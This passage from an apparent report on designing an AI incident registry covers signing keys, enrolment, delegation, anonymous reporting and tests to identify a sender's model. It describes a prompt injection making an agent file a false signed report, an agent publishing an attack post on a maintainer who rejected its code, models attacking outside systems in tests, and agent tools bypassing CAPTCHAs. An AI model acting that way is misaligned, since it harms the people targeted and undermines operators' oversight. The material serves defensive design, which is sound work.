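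Fetching keys from an address in the message creates another risk. An attacker could publish a key at its own address and, once the registry has saved a copy, sign a report with that key but give the address of another sender, A. If the registry searches its saved keys by key number alone, it finds the attacker's key, verifies the signature and credits the report to A. A has no way of noticing, because the registry never contacts A's address. Meunier and Major therefore require recipients to look up the address and the key together.

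The other risk is that an attacker gives an address inside the registry's own network, or one that returns an enormous file. The registry should block internal addresses and limit the size and duration of each download. If it accepts only registered senders, it can avoid most of this risk by fetching keys only from addresses already on its list.

### Two older machine-reporting systems

Both systems below were designed for ordinary software that fills in fixed fields. They are little help in judging an agent's written account, but they show two ways of handling the sender's identity.

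A content security policy is a set of rules a website sends to visitors' browsers, listing where its pages may load scripts, styles and other material from. When a page breaks the rules, the browser can report the violation to an address the website has chosen. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* defines the setting for that address. The sample report in MDN's *Content Security Policy Report Only* lists the page, the blocked file and the rule it broke, but has no sender's name or signature. The website sends the reporting address to every visitor, so anyone can read it and submit a false report.

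This is a reasonable choice for a website, which cannot register every visitor's browser. A false report also does little damage, because a developer can open the page and see whether the browser blocks the file. The incident registry cannot open firm A's database this way, so copying the design would leave it with accusations it could not quickly test.

Mail servers have stricter rules. *SMTP TLS Reporting* (RFC 8460; Margolis, Brotman and colleagues, 2018) defines a report, normally covering one day, that tells another organisation how many encrypted mail connections succeeded and failed. An emailed report must carry a valid signature from the reporting organisation's domain, and recipients must ignore any without one. The signature uses DKIM, an email standard in which a domain publishes its public key in the internet's naming system. The signature must cover the whole message so that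 nobody can add misleading data at the end.

The signature shows which domain sent the report, but the domain's owner could still have made up the counts. The part of RFC 8460 that requires a signature on emailed reports doesn't require one on reports submitted through a web address, so if a domain accepts both, a forger can choose the web address. The incident registry would have the same problem if it checked signatures on its programming interface but let anyone type A's name into its web form. It should label each report with the check it passed, and never treat an unsigned report as A's just because A usually signs.

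Margolis and colleagues require mail servers to deliver emailed reports even when encryption fails, since a report about that failure might otherwise never arrive. An incident registry should expect similar failures. If an incident at A also knocks out its signing system, A still needs a way to report it, even if the report stays in quarantine until someone at the registry calls A.

### Replacing and withdrawing keys

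Firms should replace their keys regularly, because a thief may have copied one without anybody noticing. To avoid an interruption, A publishes the new key next to the old one, starts signing with the new one and later removes the old one. Under Web Bot Auth, recipients can still recognise A because they identify it by the address of its keys. A registry that keeps its own list must itself link the new key to A, for instance by requiring A to sign the change with the old key. If a thief may have the old key, that signature is not enough, and the registry must confirm the change with a person at A.

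A stolen key needs to stop working immediately, and Web Bot Auth can't make that happen. A can remove the key from its published list, but recipients keep using their saved copies until these expire. Meunier and Major's sample list allows recipients to save it for 24 hours. If the registry fetched the list at 09:00 and A removed the key at 09:05, the thief could keep filing reports as A until 09:00 the next day. A could set a shorter period, though recipients would then have to download the list more often. The registry could also fetch a fresh copy before any serious step, such as publishing an accusation.

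If the registry keeps its own list, A can phone and ask it to suspend the key. An impostor could make the same call to silence A, so the registry should immediately quarantine new reports signed with the key, then call A back on a number it already had.

An unresponsive address does not show that A has removed a key. Meunier and Major tell recipients to keep their saved keys when A's address does not respond. Otherwise an outage at A would cancel its keys everywhere, possibly during the incident that A needs to report.

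Replacing the key does not help if an intruder controls A's website, because the intruder can publish a new key there. The registry can reduce this risk by telling its contact at A whenever a new key appears and waiting for confirmation before relying on the key.

### Past reports signed with a stolen key

Suppose A discovers on 20 November that someone has copied its key, and its logs show that the intruder first got in on 1 November. The deletion report reached the registry on 3 November, so its signature no longer shows that A sent it. Reports that arrived before 1 November are still good evidence, provided A has the right date for the break-in. The registry should quarantine everything signed with the key after that date and ask A which reports it sent.

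The registry should sort the reports by its own record of when each arrived, because a thief with the key can put any date in a new signature. The registry's time check would reject a backdated report submitted through the form, but the thief could still show a journalist a signed accusation dated October. The registry could expose it by showing that no such report arrived in October. The registry therefore needs to keep every signed message, along with its arrival time and the public key then in use, since A will remove the old key from its own list.

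Other evidence may confirm some reports without the signature. If the database host's log shows that B's agent deleted the 412 rows, the central claim is true even if a thief sent the report. The registry should still remove A's name as the confirmed sender and change the entry's verification status. It should also notify anyone who received an alert, because they may have relied on A's reputation when they acted on it.

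A might also falsely claim that the key was stolen, to disown a report that has become embarrassing. The registry probably cannot settle this from the signature, which looks the same whether A or a thief made it. It is safer to keep the report on file with a note that A denies sending it than to delete it at A's request.

### Why a hijacked agent still signs correctly

A hijacker can get a false report signed without stealing the key. If a prompt injection makes A's agent report a deletion that never happened, the agent sends the false report to A's signing software, which hashes it, adds the current time and a new nonce, and signs it. The report then passes all five of the registry's checks.

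Changing keys more often would not help, since the agent would use each new key. Short-lived SPIFFE certificates have the same limitation. Otsuka and colleagues write that this kind of identity authenticates "the container and not the content". A's issuing service would check the program, find the usual software on the usual machine, and give it a certificate.

A can limit the damage from a hijacked agent by keeping the private key in a separate signing service that the agent can call without being able to read the key. The hijacker can then file false reports only while controlling the agent, and cannot copy the key to use later. The service can also limit how many reports it signs per hour, require a person's approval for accusations against other firms, and log everything it signs. After a hijacking, A can use the log to tell the registry which reports to review. If the agent holds the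 key, the hijacker may have copied it, and A has to treat it as stolen.

Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each agent that an operator wants to distinguish. The registry could then suspend the hijacked agent and keep accepting reports from A's other agents. The registry still could not tell from the signature who at A is responsible for the agent. Whether it knows that depends on what it confirmed at enrolment, when it first tied the key to A.

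## Finding the person or company behind the agent

A key identifies only whatever the registry tied to it at enrolment. If the registry accepted the key from an anonymous web form, a valid signature on the deletion report shows only that the report came from the same key holder. If its staff first confirmed that A is a real company and spoke to a manager there, the signature identifies an organisation that B can complain to or sue.

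### An operator who stayed anonymous

In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the proposal was clearly AI-generated. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed it because the project requires a person to be involved in new code. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of bias. The AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* page lists the case as incident 1373 and describes the operator and the model as unidentified.

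The operator came forward anonymously six days after the post. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Records from any one provider would therefore have been incomplete.

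The operator could publish on the agent's blog, which is good evidence of control over the agent but no evidence that the rest of the account is true. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person had posed as an agent all along. There are no activity logs to check these estimates against, beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub.

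If MJ Rathbun had filed an incident report instead, a registry that enrols anyone with an email address could have blocked the account but would have had nobody to question. A named operator might also have lied, but the registry could have asked them for logs.

### What to check at enrolment

The table compares four ways to enrol a reporter. The entries for identity documents follow HackerOne's published rules, and the other costs and delays are rough estimates.

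| Check at enrolment | What the key then identifies | Cost and delay for the reporter | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (open sign-up) | Whoever created the account | Free, immediate | Nobody |
| Control of an email address or domain | Whoever controls that address or domain | Free for email, a yearly fee for a domain; minutes to a day | For domains, most individuals and staff reporting without their employer's help |
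| An identity document | One person, though not that person's employer | No listed fee; up to 72 hours, repeated every year | People without a supported document, and anyone who must stay anonymous |
| Membership of a vetted group | An organisation that has accepted the group's rules | Possibly a fee and legal review; weeks or months | Non-members, including many small firms and independent researchers |

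Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how little open sign-up establishes about who is behind an agent. The security company Wiz examined the site's unsecured database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents in an automated loop. People could also post as agents by sending an ordinary web request, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a language model or a person with a script. If an incident registry enrolled reporters this way and counted each agent as a witness, the average owner would count as 88 witnesses.

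Wiz showed that people could pose as agents, but not how many did. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean. A result below 0.5 indicated a regular schedule and suggested an agent acting alone, while a result above 1 suggested human intervention. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1 and the rest fell in between.

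Li was able to test the method after a 44-hour shutdown, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is decent evidence that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but it does not show that those owners wrote the posts, because telling an agent to post immediately disrupts its schedule as much as typing the post oneself. A person using a timer would also look like an agent. The 54.8% is therefore not a count of impostors. An incident registry also can't use the method on a sender who files only one report, because there are no gaps to measure. A later study of Moltbook, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), did not try to confirm that every account was non-human and limited its conclusions accordingly.

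Checking a domain is more useful when the reporter is a company. The registry gives the applicant a random code, the applicant publishes it in the domain's records or on its website, and the registry looks it up. This proves the applicant controls the domain, but a forger who bought a domain resembling the company's would also pass. The registry should therefore get the company's real domain from a source the applicant doesn't control, such as an official company register. It should also repeat the check periodically, because someone else can buy a domain that lapses.

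Control of A's website doesn't prove authority to accuse A's supplier either, since a web designer could publish the code. Before the registry accepts reports that might lead to a public accusation, it should call A on a number it obtained independently and record who at A is responsible for the agent.

### Identity documents at HackerOne

Since the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, has required researchers to pass an identity check before submitting to any programme that pays bounties. HackerOne's *ID Verification* says that applicants must be at least 18 and photograph an original physical document that its contractor, Veriff, supports. Applicants under 18 can ask about alternatives, but HackerOne makes no exceptions for unsupported documents. Using a VPN, which hides a user's network address, can cause a rejection. Each person may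 verify only one profile, so a banned researcher can't easily return under a new name.

Bugcrowd, a competitor, has a similar rule for the paid programmes it manages. Its *Verifying Your Identity* asks for a live selfie and a government document, and says the aim is to reduce low-quality submissions from new or rotating accounts.

It is hard to tell how well HackerOne's identity checks work. Lee (2026) reports in his November update, *Navigating the AI Wave*, that third-quarter submissions were the highest on record, 22% above the second quarter and 130% above a year earlier. The requirement did not stop the growth, though submissions might have grown faster without it. Lee also says that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving. But during the same months HackerOne hired more reviewers and expanded its use of agents that automatically close clear-cut reports, and Lee gives no separate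 figure for the identity checks.

These programmes are for human researchers, and an incident registry can learn little about an agent from a selfie. Once a person has passed the check, an agent with access to the account can submit reports until the next renewal. To deal with this, HackerOne's code of conduct makes researchers responsible for the quality of their submissions, even if a tool wrote the first draft. The registry could adopt the same rule, but it would still need to check separately that the person works for A, because a passport doesn't name an employer.

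HackerOne exempts vulnerability disclosure programmes from its identification requirement. An incident registry that pays nothing is more like these than like bounty programmes, so HackerOne's practice is a weak argument for requiring a passport from everyone who reports an incident.

Some programmes ask for a track record instead. Node.js, which maintains software for running JavaScript, requires a minimum score on HackerOne, based on a researcher's earlier reports. Since 19 February 2026, newcomers without a score have had to contact the security team through a Slack workspace, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). A registry that excludes unknown reporters from its main form should offer a similar alternative, so that an agent that witnesses a single serious incident can still report it.

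### SAFE and reporting by members

A group can also admit organisations in advance and take reports only from them. The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would work roughly this way. The Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, published the proposal for comment on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for learning from AI security incidents and near misses, without a focus on blame or enforcement.

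Members would report cases in which an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would file a first confidential report within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials, which would help with attribution because investigators could compare the key on a report with the credentials the agent held.

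The deletion at firm A might not qualify, since B's agent had permission to use the database. Under the draft, an operator would still have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation, which is a common excuse.

A recipient can use membership to identify the reporting organisation only if the group checks its members properly. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in its first eight days, which left little time for vetting. SAFE could set stricter conditions of its own.

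A members' channel also misses incidents at firms that don't join. Anthropic and OpenAI had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, shortly after both disclosed that their models had attacked outside systems during tests. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was unclear how widely the guidelines would be adopted. The proposal offers no formal legal protection for firms that disclose damaging details, which may discourage members from reporting candidly.

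### How an operator vouches for its agent

Once the registry has enrolled A, it needs to know which agents may file on A's behalf. A can sign a delegation credential, a statement that names an agent's key, what the agent may do and when the permission ends. One for A's reporting agent might contain:

```
issuer:     firm-a.example
agent key:  firm-a-reports-1
may:        file and correct incident reports
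about:      the database shared with supplier B
valid:      1 October to 31 December 2026
contact:    A's incident desk
signature:  (made with A's company key)
```

When the deletion report arrives, the registry follows the chain from the company to the report:

1. It finds A's company key in its enrolment records and uses it to verify the signature on the credential.
2. It confirms that the key named in the credential signed the report.
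3. It compares the request with the permitted acts and the permitted subject, and refuses anything the credential does not list.
4. It checks the dates and asks whether A has withdrawn the credential.

If A's agent asked the registry to shut down B's agent, both signatures would be valid but the request would fail at the third step. A thief with the key of A's agent couldn't make that request succeed either. A can also keep its company key offline, because it needs that key only when it issues or withdraws a credential.

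The credential shows that A allowed the agent to file reports of this kind, but not that anyone at A approved this one. The registry's terms should specify whether A accepts responsibility for everything the agent files. Where a report needs a person's approval, A can use CIBA, a method Otsuka and colleagues describe. The agent sends a request to A's login service, the service prompts a manager on a separate device, and the agent receives a token only if the manager agrees. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could approve requests as fast as agents make them. This should matter little for accusations against other firms, which should be rare.

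The token should name the manager and the agent separately. If the agent reuses the manager's login, the registry cannot distinguish the agent's reports from the manager's.

A verifiable credential, a format standardised by the web standards body W3C, lets an outside organisation vouch for A in much the same way. A company register could sign a statement that A is a registered business, and A could keep it in a digital wallet and show it to any registry. The incident registry would check the signature instead of investigating A. It would still have to decide which issuers to trust, since a statement that A signs about itself proves little more than a typed name. Agent Cards, which Google's A2A protocol uses to advertise an agent's name and skills, have this weakness because an operator can sign its own card but no third party confirms the contents.

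### When agents start other agents

A's agent may pass part of its work to a second agent. Each such step should narrow the permissions, a principle called scope attenuation. Suppose A allows agent 1 to read the database log and file reports, and agent 1 starts agent 2 with permission only to read the log. If agent 2 then files the deletion report, the registry should not accept it as A's report, even though every signature leads back to A.

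To apply this rule, the registry has to see every link. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets each recipient trace a chain of several agents back to the person who authorised it. Even if the registry can see the whole chain, permissions may be worded differently from one link to the next. If A's credential allows "incident reports" and the next credential allows "security notices", software cannot reliably determine whether the second permission is narrower.

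The chain can also break without anyone noticing. If agent 1 lends its key to agent 2, the two appear to the registry as a single agent with full permission. If agent 2 belongs to an outside contractor, its credential may come from a login service the registry has never dealt with. Agent 2's credential may also keep working after agent 1's is withdrawn, unless the registry rechecks every link each time a report arrives.

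Until a standard exists, the registry could accept signed reports only from agents that an enrolled operator has named directly. Other agents could still gather the evidence, but A's named agent would have to sign the report, and A would be responsible for it. This loses some detail about how the report was produced. The registry can recover some of that detail by asking A to list the other agents involved, though it would have to trust A's list.

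Standards bodies are working on delegation, but have concentrated on easier cases. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf and how to tie an agent's identity to a person's. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) limits the proposed project to agents inside businesses. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources", which are the agents that submit reports to a public form, for possible later work.

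NIST received more than 600 formal responses and was planning a demonstration project, according to the description of Galluzzo's 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the comments and invites more. The guidance isn't finished, so a registry opening now will have to start without it.

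The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. Its white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025) treats delegation from one agent to another as a separate problem. According to the Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*, existing frameworks can support agents that work within one organisation or help users reach their own data. An agent reporting to an outside registry does neither. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a draft on what should happen when an action needs approval before a system can allow it. An accusation by A's agent might need such approval.

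Two other efforts deal more directly with agents that cross company boundaries. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, is developing ODIS, an open standard for agent identity and delegation between organisations. MCP-I adds identity and delegation to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records an April meeting where a W3C community group on credentials saw a demonstration of MCP-I and banned bots from its mailing list.

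### Reports from people who cannot give a name

Suppose an engineer at B saw B's agent delete the 412 rows and fears dismissal for reporting it. A passport check would probably deter the engineer, and a domain check would require B's cooperation. Filing through one of B's agents would be worse, because B's signing service may log every report. Strict enrolment can exclude the witness with the best evidence. Wei and Heim identify anonymity as one of seven design choices for AI incident reporting systems, and it conflicts with the wish to have a responsible person behind every report.

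The European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act, accepts anonymous reports. Its whistleblower tool opened in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to AI providers, such as employees, contractors and shareholders. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that a secure inbox lets officials and reporters exchange messages without revealing the reporter's identity. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback on any action should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

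The tool is for people, but a registry could offer agents and their users a similar inbox based on a persistent pseudonymous key. The engineer would use a personal device, and the exchange would work as follows:

1. The engineer's software creates a new pair of keys, signs the report with the private key and sends the public key with it. The registry opens a case under that key and asks for no name.
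2. The registry leaves a question in the case's inbox, such as which clean-up job was running at 14:02.
3. To open the inbox, the engineer's software signs a fresh random value that the registry has supplied.
4. The software signs the answer with the same key, which links it to the report.

The registry still doesn't know whether the key holder works at B, but it can ask the key holder about details an outsider is unlikely to know and check the answers against the database host's log. It can't do this with a single anonymous message, like the tip in Philadelphia.

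An engineer who signs reports with a pseudonymous key can still be identified. The registry's server may record the engineer's network address, so the registry should avoid keeping it and should accept connections made through anonymity tools, which HackerOne's identity check rejects. A report's content can also give the engineer away, for example if it describes an event at 14:02, when only three people were on duty. Using one key for several reports builds a track record but links them all, so a careless detail in one can expose the author of the rest. If the engineer loses the key, the registry has no other way to confirm that later messages come from the same person.

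One person can also create a hundred such keys, so a hundred pseudonymous reports may come from one witness. The registry can reduce this problem by letting a separate organisation check identities and keep the names. HackerOne already does this. It checks researchers' identities, while the programmes that read the reports cannot see a researcher's verification status and can write to an alias that hides the real email address. HackerOne still knows who the researcher is, and the engineer would have to trust a similar intermediary not to tell B.

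Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce that reliance. They let someone prove a statement such as "I hold a valid employee credential from B" without showing the credential. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such proofs can also stop a recipient from linking one use of a credential to another. Preventing that linking would go too far for an incident report, because the registry needs to recognise the engineer when they answer its question. The engineer could give the proof once, at enrolment, and use a pseudonymous key for the rest of the case.

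The engineer may later want to be identified. Reports of AI Act breaches came under the EU's whistleblower protection rules on 2 August 2026, and an engineer who suffers retaliation may need to show that they filed the report. They could use the old key to sign a statement containing their name, which would be strong evidence if nobody else had access to the key.

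## Testing whether the sender is a language model, and which one

Enrolment can show the registry that A is responsible for a report, but not whether an agent, an employee or a ten-line script used A's key. The registry usually doesn't need to find out, because a true report is useful whoever or whatever wrote it. Testing for a language model is mainly worthwhile when simple scripts are filling the queue, or when investigators need to know which model and version produced a faulty report.

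Testing the sender can identify only the model that sent the report. That helps when an agent reports its own failure, but in the deletion report, A's agent accuses B's. To learn which model B's agent was using, the registry has to ask B.

### A reading test for agents

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to admit people and keep out automated visitors. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, propose a similar test that admits language models and keeps out simple scripts. The visitor has to read a long passage and answer a question about it:

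1. The service prepares a private library. Xu and Li's contains 40 passages with gaps in them, 208 names to put in the gaps, and 291 questions, each with a small program that works out the answer.
2. For each visitor, the service picks a passage and draws a random set of facts, such as which substance has which measurement. It writes these facts into the passage and calculates the answer directly from them.
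3. The visitor receives the passage and the question, but not the list of facts, and returns an answer.
4. The service evens out capitals and spacing, then compares the answer with its own.

One challenge uses a 624-word laboratory report on two receptors, two enzymes and two drugs. The sender must identify which receptor, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, a measure of the dose needed to halve an activity. The two values, 0.14 and 8.35, appear among dozens of other numbers, and the report also contains a claim that the receptors are interchangeable, followed later by a retraction.

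Eight language models attempted the same 100 questions and got 96.5% right overall, with scores from 85% to 100%. A script that looked for text near the question's keywords got 21%, and one that extracted facts with fixed patterns got 4%. A model used an average of 1,647 tokens (word fragments) per challenge, including input and output, and typically took one to six seconds. The service needed about a third of a millisecond per challenge.

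Some of the scripts' success may be luck. Twenty of the questions compared two named things, so random guessing would get about ten of them right. A registry could avoid such questions, or discard any that a simple script can solve, as Xu and Li suggest. It should also avoid subjects that might trigger a safety filter, because one stopped Claude Haiku 5.5 from answering two questions about food safety.

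A determined attacker would probably do better than 21%, since neither script was written with these passages in mind. If the service picks among its 40 passages at random, an attacker would need about 171 challenges on average to see them all. A language model could then write a program to parse each passage, after which the attacker would need no more tokens. Xu and Li therefore recommend replacing the library from time to time.

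People can also pass by reading 800 words. An earlier test of the same kind, *aCAPTCHA* (2026), also times the answer, which would exclude most people reading unaided.

### How many tries to allow

If attempts are independent, a script with a 21% success rate has a 1 − 0.79^10, or about 91%, chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Requiring three correct answers in a row cuts the script's chance on a single try to 0.21^3, or about 1%. But an honest agent whose model is right 96.5% of the time would also fail this stricter test about 10% of the time. The table adds the weakest of the eight models, which scored 85%.

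| Rule | Script gets in | Typical model turned away | Weakest model turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, one try | 21% | 3.5% | 15% |
| One question, ten tries | 91% | Almost never | Almost never |
| Three correct answers, one try | 0.9% | 10% | 39% |
| Three correct answers, two tries | 1.8% | 1% | 15% |

Allowing a second try at three questions looks like a reasonable compromise, but real attempts may not be independent. Some of the models' failures were badly formatted answers, and an agent that gets the format wrong once may do so every time. The registry also has to recognise a returning sender to count its tries. Enrolled keys allow this, but on an open form a script can start again under a new name.

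### Why an attacker with a model still gets in

Xu and Li's test shows only that a language model took part, so an attacker who uses one will pass. They compare this to malicious people solving CAPTCHAs themselves or paying others to do it. The test adds little to the attacker's costs. Passing it 10,000 times would take about 16.5 million tokens, or less than $17 at an illustrative price of one dollar per million. In the earlier example, 10,000 forged reports took the registry's reviewers 1,000 hours. The test is more useful against scripts that repeatedly send the same text, but a registry can often catch those more easily by looking for duplicates.

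An attacker can also use one pass to submit many reports. If a correct answer opens the form for an hour, a model can answer the question and a script can then submit 500 reports, which averages about three tokens per report. The registry can prevent this by tying each pass to the hash of a single report. Honest agents would then have to take the test for every report too, but this is a small burden for an agent that files one a month.

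Failing the test is a poor reason to reject a report. Suppose A runs an ordinary monitoring program that counts the rows in its database every minute and files a report when 412 disappear. The program would fail the test because it contains no language model, but its report may well be more reliable than an agent's. The registry could use the test result to decide how many reports a new sender may file, and use other checks to judge each report.

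Xu and Li suggest combining different kinds of evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor scores 100 by either passing the reading test or presenting a verified declaration that it is an agent, for instance through Web Bot Auth. This is hard to reconcile with their own point that a script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the registry should record the two results separately.

### Watching the sender instead

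Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without asking them anything. They recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site, where each visitor had to put certain products in a basket. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, scripts made 432 and agents made 216. The researchers extracted 40 features from the visits, including window size, the number of clicks and scrolls, and the pauses between actions. They trained four classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, rotating the tasks.

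The four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy. The best one labelled all 600 test visits correctly, while the two weakest mistook 46 and 47 of the 360 script visits for agents, a false pass rate of about 13%. All four recognised every human visit, but the test included only 24, from the same four people.

None of the visitors filed a report. Shopping involves searching, comparing and scrolling, whereas an agent with a finished report may only have to fill in a few boxes and press a button. The accuracy could therefore be much lower on an incident form. A programming interface has no clicks or scrolls to observe.

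### Evidence about the particular model

Knowing that a language model took part does not tell an investigator which one. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that investigators may also need to identify the model to trace harmful text to it or its provider. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish when the registry has only one report.

| Evidence | What the registry needs | What it can show from one report |
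|---|---|---|
| A model name in the report | The report | What the agent or its operator claims |
| Writing style | Preferably a few hundred words | Often the developer, if it is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI; almost never a recent version |
| Answers to test questions | A live connection to the agent | Nothing, unless the agent also answers questions |
| Browser and behaviour | A visit to the web form | Often the agent tool, rarely the model |
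| Hardware attestation | A signed statement made with the report | The software that ran, including the model if the statement covers it |

A name in the report is weak evidence because an operator can tell an agent to use any name, and a model may not know its own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four models asked to identify themselves named the right family, such as Claude or Gemini, in 314 of 320 trials but never gave the exact model. Prompts designed to confuse a model make misidentification more likely. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified their developer mostly claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

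An honest operator can also be wrong about which model it is using, because some companies that resell access to other firms' models do not always supply the one they advertise. *KBF* (2026) tested 28 such connections and found that 7 did not behave like the advertised model. Most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. The registry should therefore ask A which company it bought access from as well as which model it chose, and record the answers as A's claims.

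### What the writing gives away

Some models are now very good at recognising which developer's model wrote a text, but only for some developers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave detectors stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The best three detectors named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For the other eight developers, none did better than 35%. Identifying the model version was even harder. The best detector got it right for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

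A verdict of "Claude" is less reliable than the 98% suggests, because the same three detectors also attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. If the registry received 100 reports written by Claude and 100 by Kimi K3, a detector would label about 98 of the first group and at least 89 of the second as Claude, so only about half of the reports with that label would be Claude's. Desai and colleagues think the confusion may arise because some developers trained their models on Claude's output.

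Incident reports also differ from the texts that researchers usually test. Ko and colleagues trained a detector to assign texts of 90 to 220 words to one of five model families. It was right 99.7% of the time when the subjects and versions were familiar, 84.3% when only the versions were new, and 74.3% when both were new. A registry would often be in the last situation, because developers keep releasing new versions.

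It is easier to tell whether a person or a model wrote the text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 written by people. But knowing who wrote the text doesn't reveal who filed the report. If the engineer at A saw the deletion and asked a chatbot to tidy up the account, a detector could correctly flag the prose as AI-written, which could lead the registry to conclude wrongly that an agent sent it.

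These detectors can also threaten a source's anonymity. Claude Fable 5.2 named the authors of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of conference papers, although neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public. If the registry published the words of the engineer who used a pseudonymous key to report B, B could ask a model who wrote them. The risk is greatest for people who have published a lot online. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it described as completely unfamiliar. Rewriting a text with AI only partly protects its author, so the registry should publish its own summary of the facts and leave out details that only a few people could know.

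### Asking the model questions

If the registry can talk to the agent, it can learn more than from the report alone. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name a colour, a smell, a poet and so on, in one word each. Most models tend to give the same common answers, but each also tends to repeat some unusual ones. Parikh counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, and five answers did so 28% of the time.

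An agent would probably be harder to identify than these models, because it usually has standing instructions. In a test on 14 models, adding a single sentence of instructions lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method also picks from a fixed set of models, so it would match a new model to the most similar one in that set. An operator who wanted to hide the agent's model could send the questions to a different one.

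The questions are more useful to A if it wants to check which model it has been buying. Parikh tested 96 connections sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the advertised model. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be Google's Gemma 4. Its replies identified it as Gemma, and the seller charged for exactly the number of tokens Gemma would have used. The seller maintained that it was serving Meta's model but did not explain the token counts. Parikh found the mismatch on 2 October, and by 20 October the connection was no longer offered. A should therefore run such a test soon after an incident, while the connection is still available.

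### What the browser gives away

When an agent uses the registry's web form, the registry can identify the tool driving it from browser and connection data. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six agent tools visited websites built for the study, where most had to submit a form with three fields. Submitting a form is closer to filing a report than shopping is. Each identification used data from only one visit.

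A classifier was right 99.3% of the time when it used the network address, the way the client set up its encrypted connection, and browser details such as screen size. It was right 93.1% of the time with browser details alone, and 45.4% of the time with the connection setup alone. ChatGPT Agent stood out because it was the only tool with a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels. Settings meant to disguise a tool often made it easier to spot, because they produced combinations that ordinary browsers rarely have.

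The 99.3% figure is probably too optimistic for a public form. All the human visits came from two of the researchers' own Linux computers, and several of the tools changed noticeably during the four-month study. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) found that browser details were of limited use when several agents shared them, and that typing, scrolling and mouse movements worked better.

These fingerprints identify a tool such as OpenClaw, which can run on many models. To identify the model itself, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, ran 14 models through the same browser-control software and used a classifier to tell them apart by what they did on the page. They scored the classifier with F1, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes and falls when it misses a model's visits or attributes another model's visits to it. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten actions and 0.72 after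 a hundred. When the researchers switched to different control software, the classifier did little better than guessing. An agent that pastes a finished report into three boxes may perform only about ten actions, so a single report is unlikely to reveal its model this way.

A CAPTCHA would not keep these agents out either. OpenClaw and the browser extension Claude for Chrome, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried.

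### Hardware attestation

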